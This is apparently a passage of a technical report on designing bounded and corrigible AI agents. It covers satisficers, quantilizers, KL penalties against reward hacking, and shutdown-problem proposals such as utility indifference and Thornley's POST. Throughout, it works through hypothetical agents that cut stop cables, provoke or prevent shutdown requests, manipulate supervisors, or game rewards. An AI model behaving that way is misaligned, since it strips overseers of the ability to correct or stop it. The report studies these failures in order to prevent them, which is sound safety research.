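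If the agent can still withdraw, Buchak's rule may lead it to refuse the test. Without the test, the gamble is worth 5.39 under the rule, so the agent accepts it. With the test, the agent would gamble if the chance of winning turned out to be 80% and switch to the safe 5 units if it turned out to be 60%. That plan has a 40% chance of 11 units, a 50% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of nothing, and is worth 5.01 under the rule, so an agent that foresees switching will refuse the test. With Pettigrew's utilities and a log that records the odds when the agent accepts the gamble, the test raises the expected utility from 5.39 to 6.02, so the agent takes it. If the log instead describes the whole plan, including the decision to take the test, the value is again 5.01 and the agent refuses the test, as it would under Buchak's rule.

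## Agents that stop at good enough: satisficing and quantilizing

A risk-averse agent still takes whichever option is best by its own standard. Satisficers and quantilizers don't, because the plan with the highest score may exploit a mistake in the utility function or cause harm that the function leaves out.

### The satisficer

In symbols, a satisficer with threshold $\tau$ accepts every policy $\pi$ with $EU(\pi) \ge \tau$. Usually several policies qualify, whereas a maximizer rarely faces exact ties. A complete design therefore also needs a rule for choosing among the acceptable policies, such as taking the first one the agent finds.

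Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a satisficer that values every paperclip equally and accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 9. Suppose plan A takes little effort and makes ten paperclips with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise none, for an expected utility of exactly 9. Plan B seizes extra resources and raises the probability to 0.9999, for an expected utility of 9.999. The satisficer would accept either plan. The safety property is that once it has found A, it has no reason to go on to B.

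Armstrong's post and the discussion below it contain two ways to rewrite this agent as a maximizer. One caps the utility function, so a history with $n$ paperclips has utility $\min(n, 9)$. The other assigns utility 1 to every history with at least nine paperclips and 0 to the rest, so the agent maximizes the probability of reaching the target.

| Quantity | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected paperclips | 9 | 9.999 |
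| Expected utility, capped at 9 | 8.1 | 8.9991 |
| Probability of reaching the target | 0.9 | 0.9999 |

Both rewritten agents choose B. If a third plan offered a probability of 0.999999 by seizing still more, they would choose that. Armstrong notes that a maximizer with bounded utility may keep recounting its paperclips because each recount makes it slightly more certain of how many it has. The cap removes the incentive to make more paperclips but leaves the incentive to become more certain of having enough.

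As one commenter points out, the satisficer behaves as if its goal were $\min(E[n], 9)$, which caps the expected value of $n$, whereas the capped agent maximizes $E[\min(n, 9)]$, which caps $n$ itself. The satisficer's formula gives the same value to every plan that reaches the threshold and lower values to plans that fall short. No utility function over histories can reproduce both features, just as none can reproduce the 50% threshold on gambling at the start of this report.

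The rewriting does improve on the satisficer in one case raised by the same commenter, a $10^{-100}$ chance of making $10^{101}$ paperclips. The satisficer accepts this absurd gamble because the expected number of paperclips is 10, but both rewritten agents prefer almost anything else.

A designer could try to restore the stopping point by penalizing resource use. If plan B uses 100 more units than plan A, a penalty of 0.01 paperclips per unit makes A the better plan for an agent that values expected paperclips. But this agent still looks for the best trade-off, so it will prefer any plan that gains the extra certainty with fewer resources, or by using something the designer forgot to penalize. The satisficer could stop without the designer listing everything it should leave alone.

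Another commenter proposes a utility of 9 whenever the *expected* number of paperclips is at least 9. This repeats the satisficer's rule and requires an extended history that records the agent's expectation. Another participant notes that if the agent must keep its expectation above the threshold over time, it will blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it gets there, so that no bad news can lower the expectation.

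The satisficer's weakness is that its threshold does not rule out terrible plans or make them unlikely. For example, building a maximizer and letting it run would also reach the threshold. Armstrong's argument that satisficers become maximizers starts from this possibility.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a more exact form of satisficing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. Given a utility function, a fraction $q$ and a base distribution $\gamma$, the agent does the following:

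1. It ranks all actions by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed have a total probability of $q$ under $\gamma$. If the last action would take the total over $q$, the agent counts only part of that action's probability.
3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under $\gamma$.

With $q = 1$, the agent imitates the base distribution $\gamma$. As $q$ approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer that chooses only among actions with nonzero probability under $\gamma$.

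The guarantee follows from the last step. Restricting the draw to a fraction $q$ of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most $1/q$, so the quantilizer's probabilities $Q$ satisfy $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ causes and the utility function ignores. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

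Expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 1,000, and the one with the highest score is catastrophic.

| $q$ | Actions in the draw | Average score | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 950.5 | 1% |
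| 0.01 | 10 | 995.5 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

A maximizer is certain to cause the catastrophe, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes it 1% of the time. Most of the benefit comes from the first reductions in $q$. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average score by less than 5% and makes the catastrophe ten times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a designer can keep lowering $q$ for better performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm.

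The guarantee covers only harm, but a designer may also care about benefits that the utility function leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines this case. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 actions include telling a supervisor, which has a hidden benefit of 1, and the other 100 have a hidden harm of 9. The hidden effects average zero under the base distribution. If telling the supervisor takes time and so lowers the score, the 100 harmful actions score highest, and the quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes an average hidden harm of 9. Carey proves that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

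Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For example, if a catastrophe requires one particular choice at each of six steps, and a person makes each of those choices 10% of the time, the person causes the catastrophe once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes separately at each step with $q = 0.1$ will cause it every time if those choices score highest. If the agent instead quantilizes once, over complete policies, the risk is at most one in 100,000.

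In Carey's experiments, quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. Agents trained to maximize the stated reward gamed it in all three, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball, the only one of the three tasks with a theoretical guarantee.

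It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer at scale. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI calls training one an open problem. The obvious candidate for a base distribution is a generative model trained on human behaviour, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this gives up the formal guarantee about how much worse than a person the agent can be, because the bound then compares the agent with the model, which may also imitate dangerous agents. The post adds that the gain in optimization is small relative to how much it loosens the bound. Choosing from the top tenth gives about 3.3 bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the bound on harm.

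### Rewriting the quantilizer

The quantilizer's behaviour is optimal for some utility function, but that function must give the same utility to every action the quantilizer might choose. This is true of any policy that randomizes, because if one action had a higher utility than the others, always taking it would be better than choosing at random.

Suppose we assign a utility of 1 to each of the top 100 actions and 0 to the rest. The quantilizer maximizes this function, with an expected utility of 1, but so does an agent that always takes the catastrophic action. The guarantee depends on the cap $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$, which an agent that only maximizes has no reason to respect. Even a tiny error in the utilities would break the tie and make the agent take a single action every time.

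A designer could get round this by putting the random draw into the environment. The extended history would include a random number, and the utility would be 1 if the agent took the action that a quantilizer would have drawn with that number. Quantilizing is then the only optimal policy, but the utility function is trivial, because calculating it requires running the quantilizer.

### Maximizing against the worst possible cost

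More interestingly, the quantilizer maximizes expected utility subject to a limit on expected harm. Suppose the designer knows only that the hidden harm of an action drawn from the base distribution $\gamma$ averages at most $k$. All of that harm could come from a single action, so the agent can guarantee expected harm of at most $k/q$ only if it chooses each action $a$ with probability at most $\gamma(a)/q$.

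To maximize expected utility, the agent gives the best action as much probability as these limits allow, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. With 1,000 equally likely actions and $q = 0.1$, it gives 1% to each of the top 100, which is the quantilizer's rule. Taylor proved that no other strategy achieves more expected utility with the same guarantee.

The same reasoning can determine $q$. Let $k = 5$, so the 1,000 actions have at most 5,000 units of hidden harm between them. If the agent draws from the top $m$ actions, the worst case is that all the harm lies on one of these, and the expected harm is $5{,}000/m$. The score minus this harm is

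$$1{,}000 - \frac{m-1}{2} - \frac{5{,}000}{m},$$

which is highest at $m = 100$, where it equals 900.5. The best fraction is therefore 0.1. If the designer has underestimated the harm by a factor of ten, the agent should have drawn from about 316 actions, so this method answers one question from *Embedded Agency* only by relying on an answer to another.

This worst-case objective is not the expectation of any utility function over histories. An agent that always takes action 1,000 has a guaranteed result of $1{,}000 - 5{,}000 = -4{,}000$, and one that always takes action 999 has −4,001. If the agent tosses a coin between them, the harm can lie on only one of the two, so the guaranteed result is $999.5 - 2{,}500 = -1{,}500.5$. This makes the coin toss much better than either action alone, whereas an expected-utility maximizer would have to value it halfway between them.

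The difference arises because the worst cost function depends on the policy. When the agent concentrates on one action, the worst cost function puts the harm on that action. A utility function over histories must fix the utility of each history before the agent chooses a policy. We can fix the costs at their most damaging overall, which here lowers every score above 900.5 to 900.5. The result is the capped utility function from the paperclip example. The quantilizer is optimal for this function, but so is always taking action 1,000.

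### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models use a related method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a *reward model* on people's preferences and then train the language model to produce text that scores highly. To keep the trained model close to a *reference policy*, usually an earlier version of the same model, they subtract a penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to control theory and gives the objective as

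$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, a), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,a) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{a(y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $a$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ favours outputs that are unlikely under $a$. Its unit here is the nat.

The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near outputs that the reward model was trained on and whose language is known to be reasonable.

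Only half of this objective can become a utility function over histories. We can split it into

$$E_\pi\big[r(y) + \beta \ln a(y)\big] \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi(y).$$

The first part is an ordinary expected utility that penalizes unusual outputs. The second part rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely, and depends on how likely the policy was to produce each output. In the example with 1,000 equally likely actions, $\ln a$ is the same for all of them, so the penalty doesn't affect which action an agent chooses if it maximizes only the first part. That agent takes the catastrophic action every time. Carey makes a similar objection to any method that adds reward and imitation and then picks the single best action.

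Even the full penalty gives weaker protection than the quantilizer's rule. With $\beta = 100$, the penalized agent takes the catastrophic action about 1% of the time, as does the quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. If a mistake in the reward model raises that action's score from 1,000 to 2,000, the penalized agent's risk rises to more than 99%. The quantilizer's risk is still 1%, because it uses only the ranking of the actions.

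How much this matters depends on how often large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, where large ones are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed errors, where they are less rare. Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, and the reward model overrates one output in $R^2$ by at least $R$. One in a trillion outputs then has an error of a million or more. A policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand attempts gains at least 1,000 units of average reward with a divergence of only about 0.02 nats, even though it may do nothing useful. Now suppose errors follow a light-tailed exponential distribution, where one output in $e^R$ has an error above $R$. The one-in-a-trillion error is then about 28, and the same change in policy gains about 0.03 units. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed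 error, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes another limit. The best policy multiplies every reference probability by a positive number, so it can still produce any bad output that the reference policy can. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a faulty reward can move the policy but does not correct the reward. The paper also cites two projects from 2025 that trained language models to reason without such a penalty. One of them argued that developers need not prevent a large departure from the original model if it improves reasoning. Developers who drop the penalty because they find they can do without it also lose any safety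 property that depends on it.

### Other ways of measuring distance

The usual penalty compares what two policies do at each step, which can miss large differences in where they end up. A car may steer like a human driver except at one bend, yet that one difference may leave it off the road for the rest of the trip. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend comparing how often the policies visit each combination of state and action. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of the ratio between the two frequencies and subtracts 1. Assuming that the stated reward correlates with the true one under the reference policy, they prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. They found that their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose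 control, and in training a language model. The usual penalty was also hard to tune in some environments.

How much risk a limit allows depends heavily on the measure of distance. The table shows four measures of how far the quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ from the 1,000-action example is from the base distribution, and how likely the catastrophic action could become under each without exceeding that distance.

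| Measure of distance | Value for the quantilizer | Highest risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio for any action | 10 | 1% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 9.6% |
| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | 43% |
| Total variation (share of probability moved) | 0.9 | 90.1% |

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a limit on total variation from a reference policy, only actions that maximize the stated utility gain probability, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

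Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that Laidlaw and colleagues' method still relies on one fixed reward and gives only a weak worst-case guarantee. They train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the stated one. This objective resembles the quantilizer's guarantee, with a known correlation in place of a known average harm, and for the same reason it is not a utility function over histories. In five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case results.

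Their bound guarantees that a draw from the top 100 of our 1,000 actions improves on the reference policy only if the stated reward has a correlation of at least 0.85 with the true reward. For always taking the top action, the correlation must exceed 0.998. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward where the reference policy never goes, so that reward could be arbitrarily bad there.

### Imitation in new situations

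All these methods need a reference policy that is safe in the situations the agent will meet. Cohen and colleagues study a reference policy that predicts what a trusted person would do, using Bayesian reasoning about every computable explanation of the person's past behaviour. When something happens for the first time, many explanations fit the past equally well but predict different behaviour next. One of them is that the person will start to maximize the agent's reward. If the event and the reward function are both simple to describe, this explanation is simple too, so a careful predictor can't rule it out.

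The agent can therefore wait for an unprecedented event and then switch to nearly optimal behaviour while adding little KL divergence, even if the person would never behave that way. The bound on this added divergence doesn't depend on how long the predictor has observed the person. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

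They also ran an experiment in which an agent played a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the agent got more reward the more positive the student sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 20 nats over the whole conversation. It learned to say nothing, so that the student would say nothing either. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence. Another language model compared these transcripts with transcripts from the untrained model and preferred the latter 89% of the time. With a limit of 10 nats, it still preferred the latter 85% of the time.

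With a divergence of 10 nats, an agent can do with certainty what the reference policy does once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations looks like these, so the agent probably diverged much more from people than from the model that imitates them. The experiment shows that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with little divergence, but it does not confirm the whole theory, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

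Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the person's behaviour assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator.

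### The cost of thinking

The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s, had in mind people who lack the time and knowledge to find the best option. This suggests another rewriting, in which we treat thinking as an action, record it in the history and subtract utility for the time and effort it takes. An agent that stops early may then be maximizing the adjusted utility.

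Suppose our agent can find actions only by drawing them at random from the 1,000, and each draw costs 5 units. If its best find so far has a score of $v$, another draw improves on it by an average of

$$\frac{(1{,}000-v)(1{,}001-v)}{2{,}000}.$$

This is 5.05 at a score of 900 and 4.95 at 901, so the agent keeps drawing until it finds an action that scores at least 901. It therefore behaves exactly like a satisficer with a threshold of 901. Each of the top 100 actions is equally likely to come up first, so the agent also behaves exactly like the quantilizer with $q = 0.1$, including the 1% risk of catastrophe. Neither rule appears in the utility function, and stopping at 901 or above is strictly better than any other plan, because the randomness now comes from the search.

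This is the most successful rewriting of bounded optimization so far, but it preserves the safety property only while the penalty for thinking stays high. If faster hardware reduces the penalty to 0.05 units per draw, the agent holds out for the top ten actions and the risk rises to 10%. At 0.0005 units, it accepts only the catastrophic action. Raising the stakes without raising the penalty has a similar effect. The agent also has a reason to reduce the penalty, because it expects to net 900.5 units at the original penalty and 990.5 at 0.05 units per draw. It would therefore give up as much as 90 units for the faster hardware. A better search method could remove the protection altogether by letting the agent go straight to the top of the ranking, whereas the quantilizer would still draw from the top tenth.

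The rewriting also assumes that the agent knows when to stop. To work out the threshold of 901, the agent has to know how the scores are distributed and evaluate the formula, which takes further effort. The calculation may not be worth that effort, but to find out, the agent would have to estimate the likely gain, which takes another calculation, and so on without end.

At some point the agent has to follow a procedure without first calculating whether it is worth the computation it takes. The designer can do that calculation in advance, by working out which program gets the best results on the available hardware and installing it. Expected utility then explains why the designer chose the program, but the running agent follows a stopping rule. If the hardware or the task changes, the rule may no longer be the best one, and the agent will keep following it unless its program also includes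 a search for a better one.

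## Deference to instructions and shutdown

A stopping rule tells the agent when it has done enough, but designers also want people to be able to stop the agent at a moment it didn't choose. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops. Elliott Thornley asks for less, requiring that the agent shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

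Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a request, because people might want an agent heading for a catastrophe to encourage its own shutdown. That reason does not apply to ordinary tasks.

### A task worth 10

Suppose an agent has a task worth 10 units if nobody stops it and nothing if somebody does. If the agent doesn't interfere, there is a 0.5 probability that a person will ask it to stop. The agent can give up 1 unit to prevent the request, for example by cutting a cable, or to guarantee it, for example by setting off an alarm. The safety property is that the agent does neither, and stops if asked.

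The designer first subtracts 30 from the utility of any history in which the agent ignores a request to stop. The agent would now obey such a request, since stopping is worth 0 and carrying on is worth −20. But leaving the cable intact has an expected utility of 5, while cutting it to prevent any request guarantees 9, so the agent cuts the cable and avoids the penalty, since no one can make a request for it to ignore.

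The designer then keeps the penalty and adds a reward for stopping when asked:

| Reward for obeying | Value of task | Leave alone | Prevent request | Provoke request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 15 | 10 | 12.5 | 9 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 19 | 9 |

A reward of 15 makes the agent set off the alarm. A reward of exactly 10 compensates it for the lost task, so interfering would waste a unit. If the task becomes worth 20 and the compensation stays at 10, the agent cuts the cable again.

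In general, let $v$ be the value of the task, $c$ the compensation, $p$ the probability of a request and $k$ the loss from interfering. The agent does better by preventing the request than by leaving it alone when $p(v-c) > k$, and better by provoking it when $(1-p)(c-v) > k$. In the example, the compensation can differ from the task's value by up to 2 units without giving the agent a reason to interfere. This margin shrinks as $k$ falls, and when $k = 0$ the compensation must equal the task's value exactly.

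Thornley has a theorem to the same effect, which Thorstad sets out. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button, it will reliably prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will cause one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by working backwards from its later choices, and that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards.

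A designer might reject the last assumption and penalize tampering itself. With no compensation and a penalty of 5 for interfering, cutting the cable is worth 4 and leaving it alone is worth 5. But if the task is worth 20, cutting the cable is worth 14 and leaving it alone is worth 10, so the penalty must grow with the stakes. The designer must also define tampering. Flattering a supervisor out of sending a request probably counts, but doing such good work that the supervisor has no reason to send one does not. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) expects developers to train an aversion to tampering but doubts that it will be strong and general enough to rely on.

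### Recomputing the compensation

Stuart Armstrong proposed a method called *utility indifference* in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in 2015. It recalculates the compensation whenever the prospects change, by adding a correction term to the utility of histories in which a request arrives:

$$C = E[U \mid \text{no request}] - E[U \mid \text{request}].$$

$C$ is 10 when the task is worth 10 and 20 when it is worth 20. In the second case, the agent leaves the request alone because 20 is greater than 19.

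No fixed utility for the stopped history can provide the right compensation in every environment. Suppose a task yields 20 units if it succeeds, and the agent has a 50% chance of success in one environment and a 100% chance in another. In both, the agent is asked to stop before it has started work, and it complies. The two histories are identical, but the compensation must be between 8 and 12 units in the first environment and between 18 and 22 in the second. The correction therefore needs an extended history that records what the agent expected to achieve.

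Even with the right correction, the agent has no reason to keep the stop mechanism working. If the cable is fraying and repairing it would reduce the agent's total from 10 units to 9.9, the agent leaves it alone. If removing the cable would speed up the task enough to gain 0.1 units, the agent removes it. Thornley explains that Armstrong's agents behave as if they were certain that nobody will shut them down, and says the same of a related design by Koen Holtman.

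That false certainty also distorts their plans. Suppose a request is 99% likely, and the agent can either produce 6 units before it could arrive or work on a slower project that produces 10 units afterwards, but only if the request doesn't come. With the correction, the agent values the slow project at 10 units, so it chooses that project and produces 0.1 units on average.

A further problem, which Soares and colleagues called *managing the news*, is that the agent has an incentive to cause its own shutdown after bad news and prevent it after good news. Suppose the task will turn out to be worth 0 or 20, with equal probability, and the agent can give up 1 unit to build a device that triggers a stop request if the news is bad and blocks requests if it is good. With the device, the task is always worth 20 if no request comes, so the correction raises the utility of the stopped histories to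 20 as well. The agent therefore values building the device at 19 and leaving requests alone at 10, although the average output with the device is still only 10 before subtracting the 1 unit.

### What somebody could have done

People usually want to be *able* to stop an agent, whether or not they ever do. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind *modal* because they concern what is possible. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever returning.

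They let a modal reward depend on the current state, the action and the environment's whole transition function, which gives the probability that each action leads to each next state. Their Theorem 3 shows that for any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary step-by-step reward ranks all policies in the same way. It also shows that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is *vacuous*.

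To prove the positive part, we fix the transition function, compute the modal reward for each state and action, and use the resulting numbers as an ordinary reward. A designer who did this for the instruction about the start state would have to list every state from which the agent can get back there, which requires detailed knowledge of the environment. The negative part follows from the definition of "vacuous", by which a modal reward is vacuous exactly when one ordinary reward can match it in every environment. The theorem is therefore informative about a particular task only to the extent that we have reason to think the task isn't vacuous.

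Applying the theorem to deference is an inference, because Skalse and Abate's instruction concerns what the agent itself could do, while deference concerns what a person could do to the agent. The theorem is also about step-by-step rewards. Its positive part carries over to utility functions over histories, since a sum of such rewards is such a function, but its negative part doesn't automatically, because these functions can express more.

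Suppose an agent must clear either the left or the right corridor of a building, and clearing a corridor destroys any cable in it. The stop cable runs through the left corridor in one building and the right corridor in another, and the designer wants the agent to spare it. If nobody ever sends a stop request, both buildings have the same two possible histories, one in which the agent clears the left corridor and one in which it clears the right. A utility function over histories can't rank these two histories in opposite orders for the two buildings. The designer can avoid this problem by recording the cable's position in the state, but must then also record everything else that a stop request depends on.

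If people sometimes send requests, in some histories the agent will receive a request and carry on. The designer can penalize those histories, but the same penalty made the agent in the first example prevent requests.

### Preferences about more than the future

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more optimistic about utility functions over histories. He responds to the argument that a very capable agent will care only about how the world ends up, and will therefore resist anyone who might get in the way. Byrnes agrees that preferences purely about future states conflict with letting people switch the agent off, but argues that people have other kinds of preference too. For example, someone may want to go to the football game. "Going to the football game" covers present actions, expectations about the afternoon and later results, and people can easily tell whether a plan fits it.

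Byrnes suggests that an AI could use concepts of this sort to score each plan on how well it fits "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then combine the two scores. Cutting the cable would do badly on the second score, and so would flattering the supervisor if the AI's concept of human control is good enough. That learned concept replaces the designer's list of forbidden ways to interfere.

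One commenter replied that control concerns what the AI *would* do if someone asked, so it isn't a feature of what actually happens. Byrnes offered a ranking in which the best history is one where he never presses the switch, the next best is one where he presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is one where he presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter pointed out that this gives the AI a reason to manipulate him. The agent with only a penalty for ignoring requests, which preferred 9 to 5, has the same ranking. This ranking rewards a match between pressing and turning off, but people want the pressing to *cause* the turning off.

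Byrnes answered that an outside judge could score complete histories for how deferential the AI was, marking down those in which it manipulated people or disabled the switch. The score could also depend on what the AI's algorithm was trying to do. The commenter then raised a problem of self-reference. Suppose the judge gives the highest score to a history in which the AI runs a simple program. An AI that searches through many programs and decides to imitate that one is running a different program, so it can't bring about that history. The rewriting also faces a problem if the utility function has to depend on whether the AI's algorithm is deferential, because it then comes close to rewarding the AI for following the deferential rule.

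Another critic objected that a restriction to final states can't explain why Soares and colleagues found the problem hard, because they had already defined utility over complete short histories (an action, an observation and another action). A third critic wanted Byrnes to write his proposal as mathematics in a toy environment. Byrnes said that nobody knows how to formalize such concepts, and that he was only rebutting a claim that this line of research is doomed. He had also become somewhat more sceptical of it.

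### A request as evidence

Thorstad thinks an agent can defer without a special term for shutdown. He gives the example of his dog, who wants to eat something but prefers to drop it when Thorstad asks. Similarly, a request to stop can change what an artificial agent believes will happen if it carries on. An agent that cares about human preferences will also value a history in which it respects the request.

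Suppose people ask the agent to stop in exactly those cases where finishing the task would do 20 units of harm. If the agent doesn't influence whether they ask, and obeys when they do, its expected utility is 5. Ignoring the request gives −5, preventing it −6 and provoking it −1. An agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility therefore defers, even though its utility function doesn't mention requests.

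The agent prefers to obey only while it trusts the person's judgement. If it concludes that people ask out of needless worry, and that finishing after a request is worth 4 units on average, then ignoring the request is worth 7 units, preventing it 6 and obeying it 5. Thorstad answers that an agent needn't share all of people's values to take an emphatic warning of catastrophe seriously. He argues that anyone who expects the agent to dismiss such a warning must defend the assumption that it will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. That is a fair demand, but a design that assumes these failures are absent can't protect against them.

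*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of an *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without fully knowing them. Each act in its model has one component for whether the machine shuts down and another for everything else, and preferences over each component must not depend on the other. The person sends a shutdown instruction along with information about their preferences.

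### Ranking the terms of the utility function

The last words of that title refer to utilities in which no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another. A designer could use one to handle the growing stakes in the first example. The agent would compare plans first by a deference term and consider the task only to break ties. This ranking violates the continuity axiom, so no single real-valued utility function can represent it over all lotteries.

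The choice of top-ranked term matters as much as the ranking:

| Top-ranked aim | Leave alone | Prevent request | Provoke request | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the chance of obeying a request | 50% | 0% | 100% | Provoke |
| Minimize the chance of ignoring a request | 0% | 0% | 0% | Tie, so the task decides: prevent |
| Minimize the chance of ignoring or interfering with a request | 0% | 100% | 100% | Leave alone |

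Even if the task is worth a million units, the third agent leaves the cable alone and the first sets off the alarm. The first does this because ranking makes a mistaken term as powerful as a correct one. The third agent may also be useless, because it will do nothing if ordinary work has a one-in-a-billion chance of accidentally blocking a request and sitting still has none.

In 2025 Aran Nayebi proposed an agent whose utility function has five separate terms, for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The task reward is bounded, and the weights are far enough apart that each term overrides those listed after it. Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game with partial information. For longer interactions, he bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned the terms with small errors.

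If the task reward is bounded, finite weights can imitate a ranking, but only when options differ greatly in the top term. Suppose interfering lowers utility by 1,000 units and the task is worth at most 10. The agent will never choose a plan that is certain to interfere. But it will accept a plan that gains 9 units on the task and raises the chance of interfering by half a percentage point, because the added risk reduces expected utility by only 5 units.

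### Leaving different lengths unranked

Every compensation scheme must specify how good it is to stop early compared with finishing the task, and the agent interferes if it values either one too much more than the other. Thornley proposes an agent that doesn't make this comparison. *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier post that sets out the idea, suggests training agents to lack a preference between any two histories of different lengths, where length is the time until shutdown. The agent may have almost any preferences between histories of equal length. Thornley calls this condition *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST.

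He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This agent has a preferential gap, like the person who can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album, but no improvement to either option would make it prefer one.

It may seem that such an agent would toss a coin to decide whether to cut the cable. Thornley replies that a capable agent outside a toy environment never chooses between certain lengths. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise that probability, and it would accept absurd bets against that length. Every option therefore leaves every length possible, and cutting the cable only changes the odds:

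| Option | If stopped early | If not stopped | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 (50% likely) | 10 (50% likely) | 5 |
| Cut the cable | −1 (1% likely) | 9 (99% likely) | 8.9 |
| Set off the alarm | −1 (99% likely) | 9 (1% likely) | −0.9 |

A maximizer cuts the cable, even though leaving things alone is better by 1 unit at every length. The other two options differ only in how likely each length is.

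To get from this to a choice, Thornley needs the further principle that an agent that lacks a preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability between them. For example, if an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick your flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours on it, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to make pistachio more likely. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach agents this, since users don't want an agent to spend their money bribing a barista for one of two identical cups of coffee rather than the other.

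Together with POST, extended from histories to lotteries, the principle implies *Neutrality*: the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between lengths. Our agent therefore leaves the request alone, and would do the same if the task were worth 20 or a million. The designer doesn't have to calculate compensation or define tampering. The result depends on interference making the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting shutdown takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goals.

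### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

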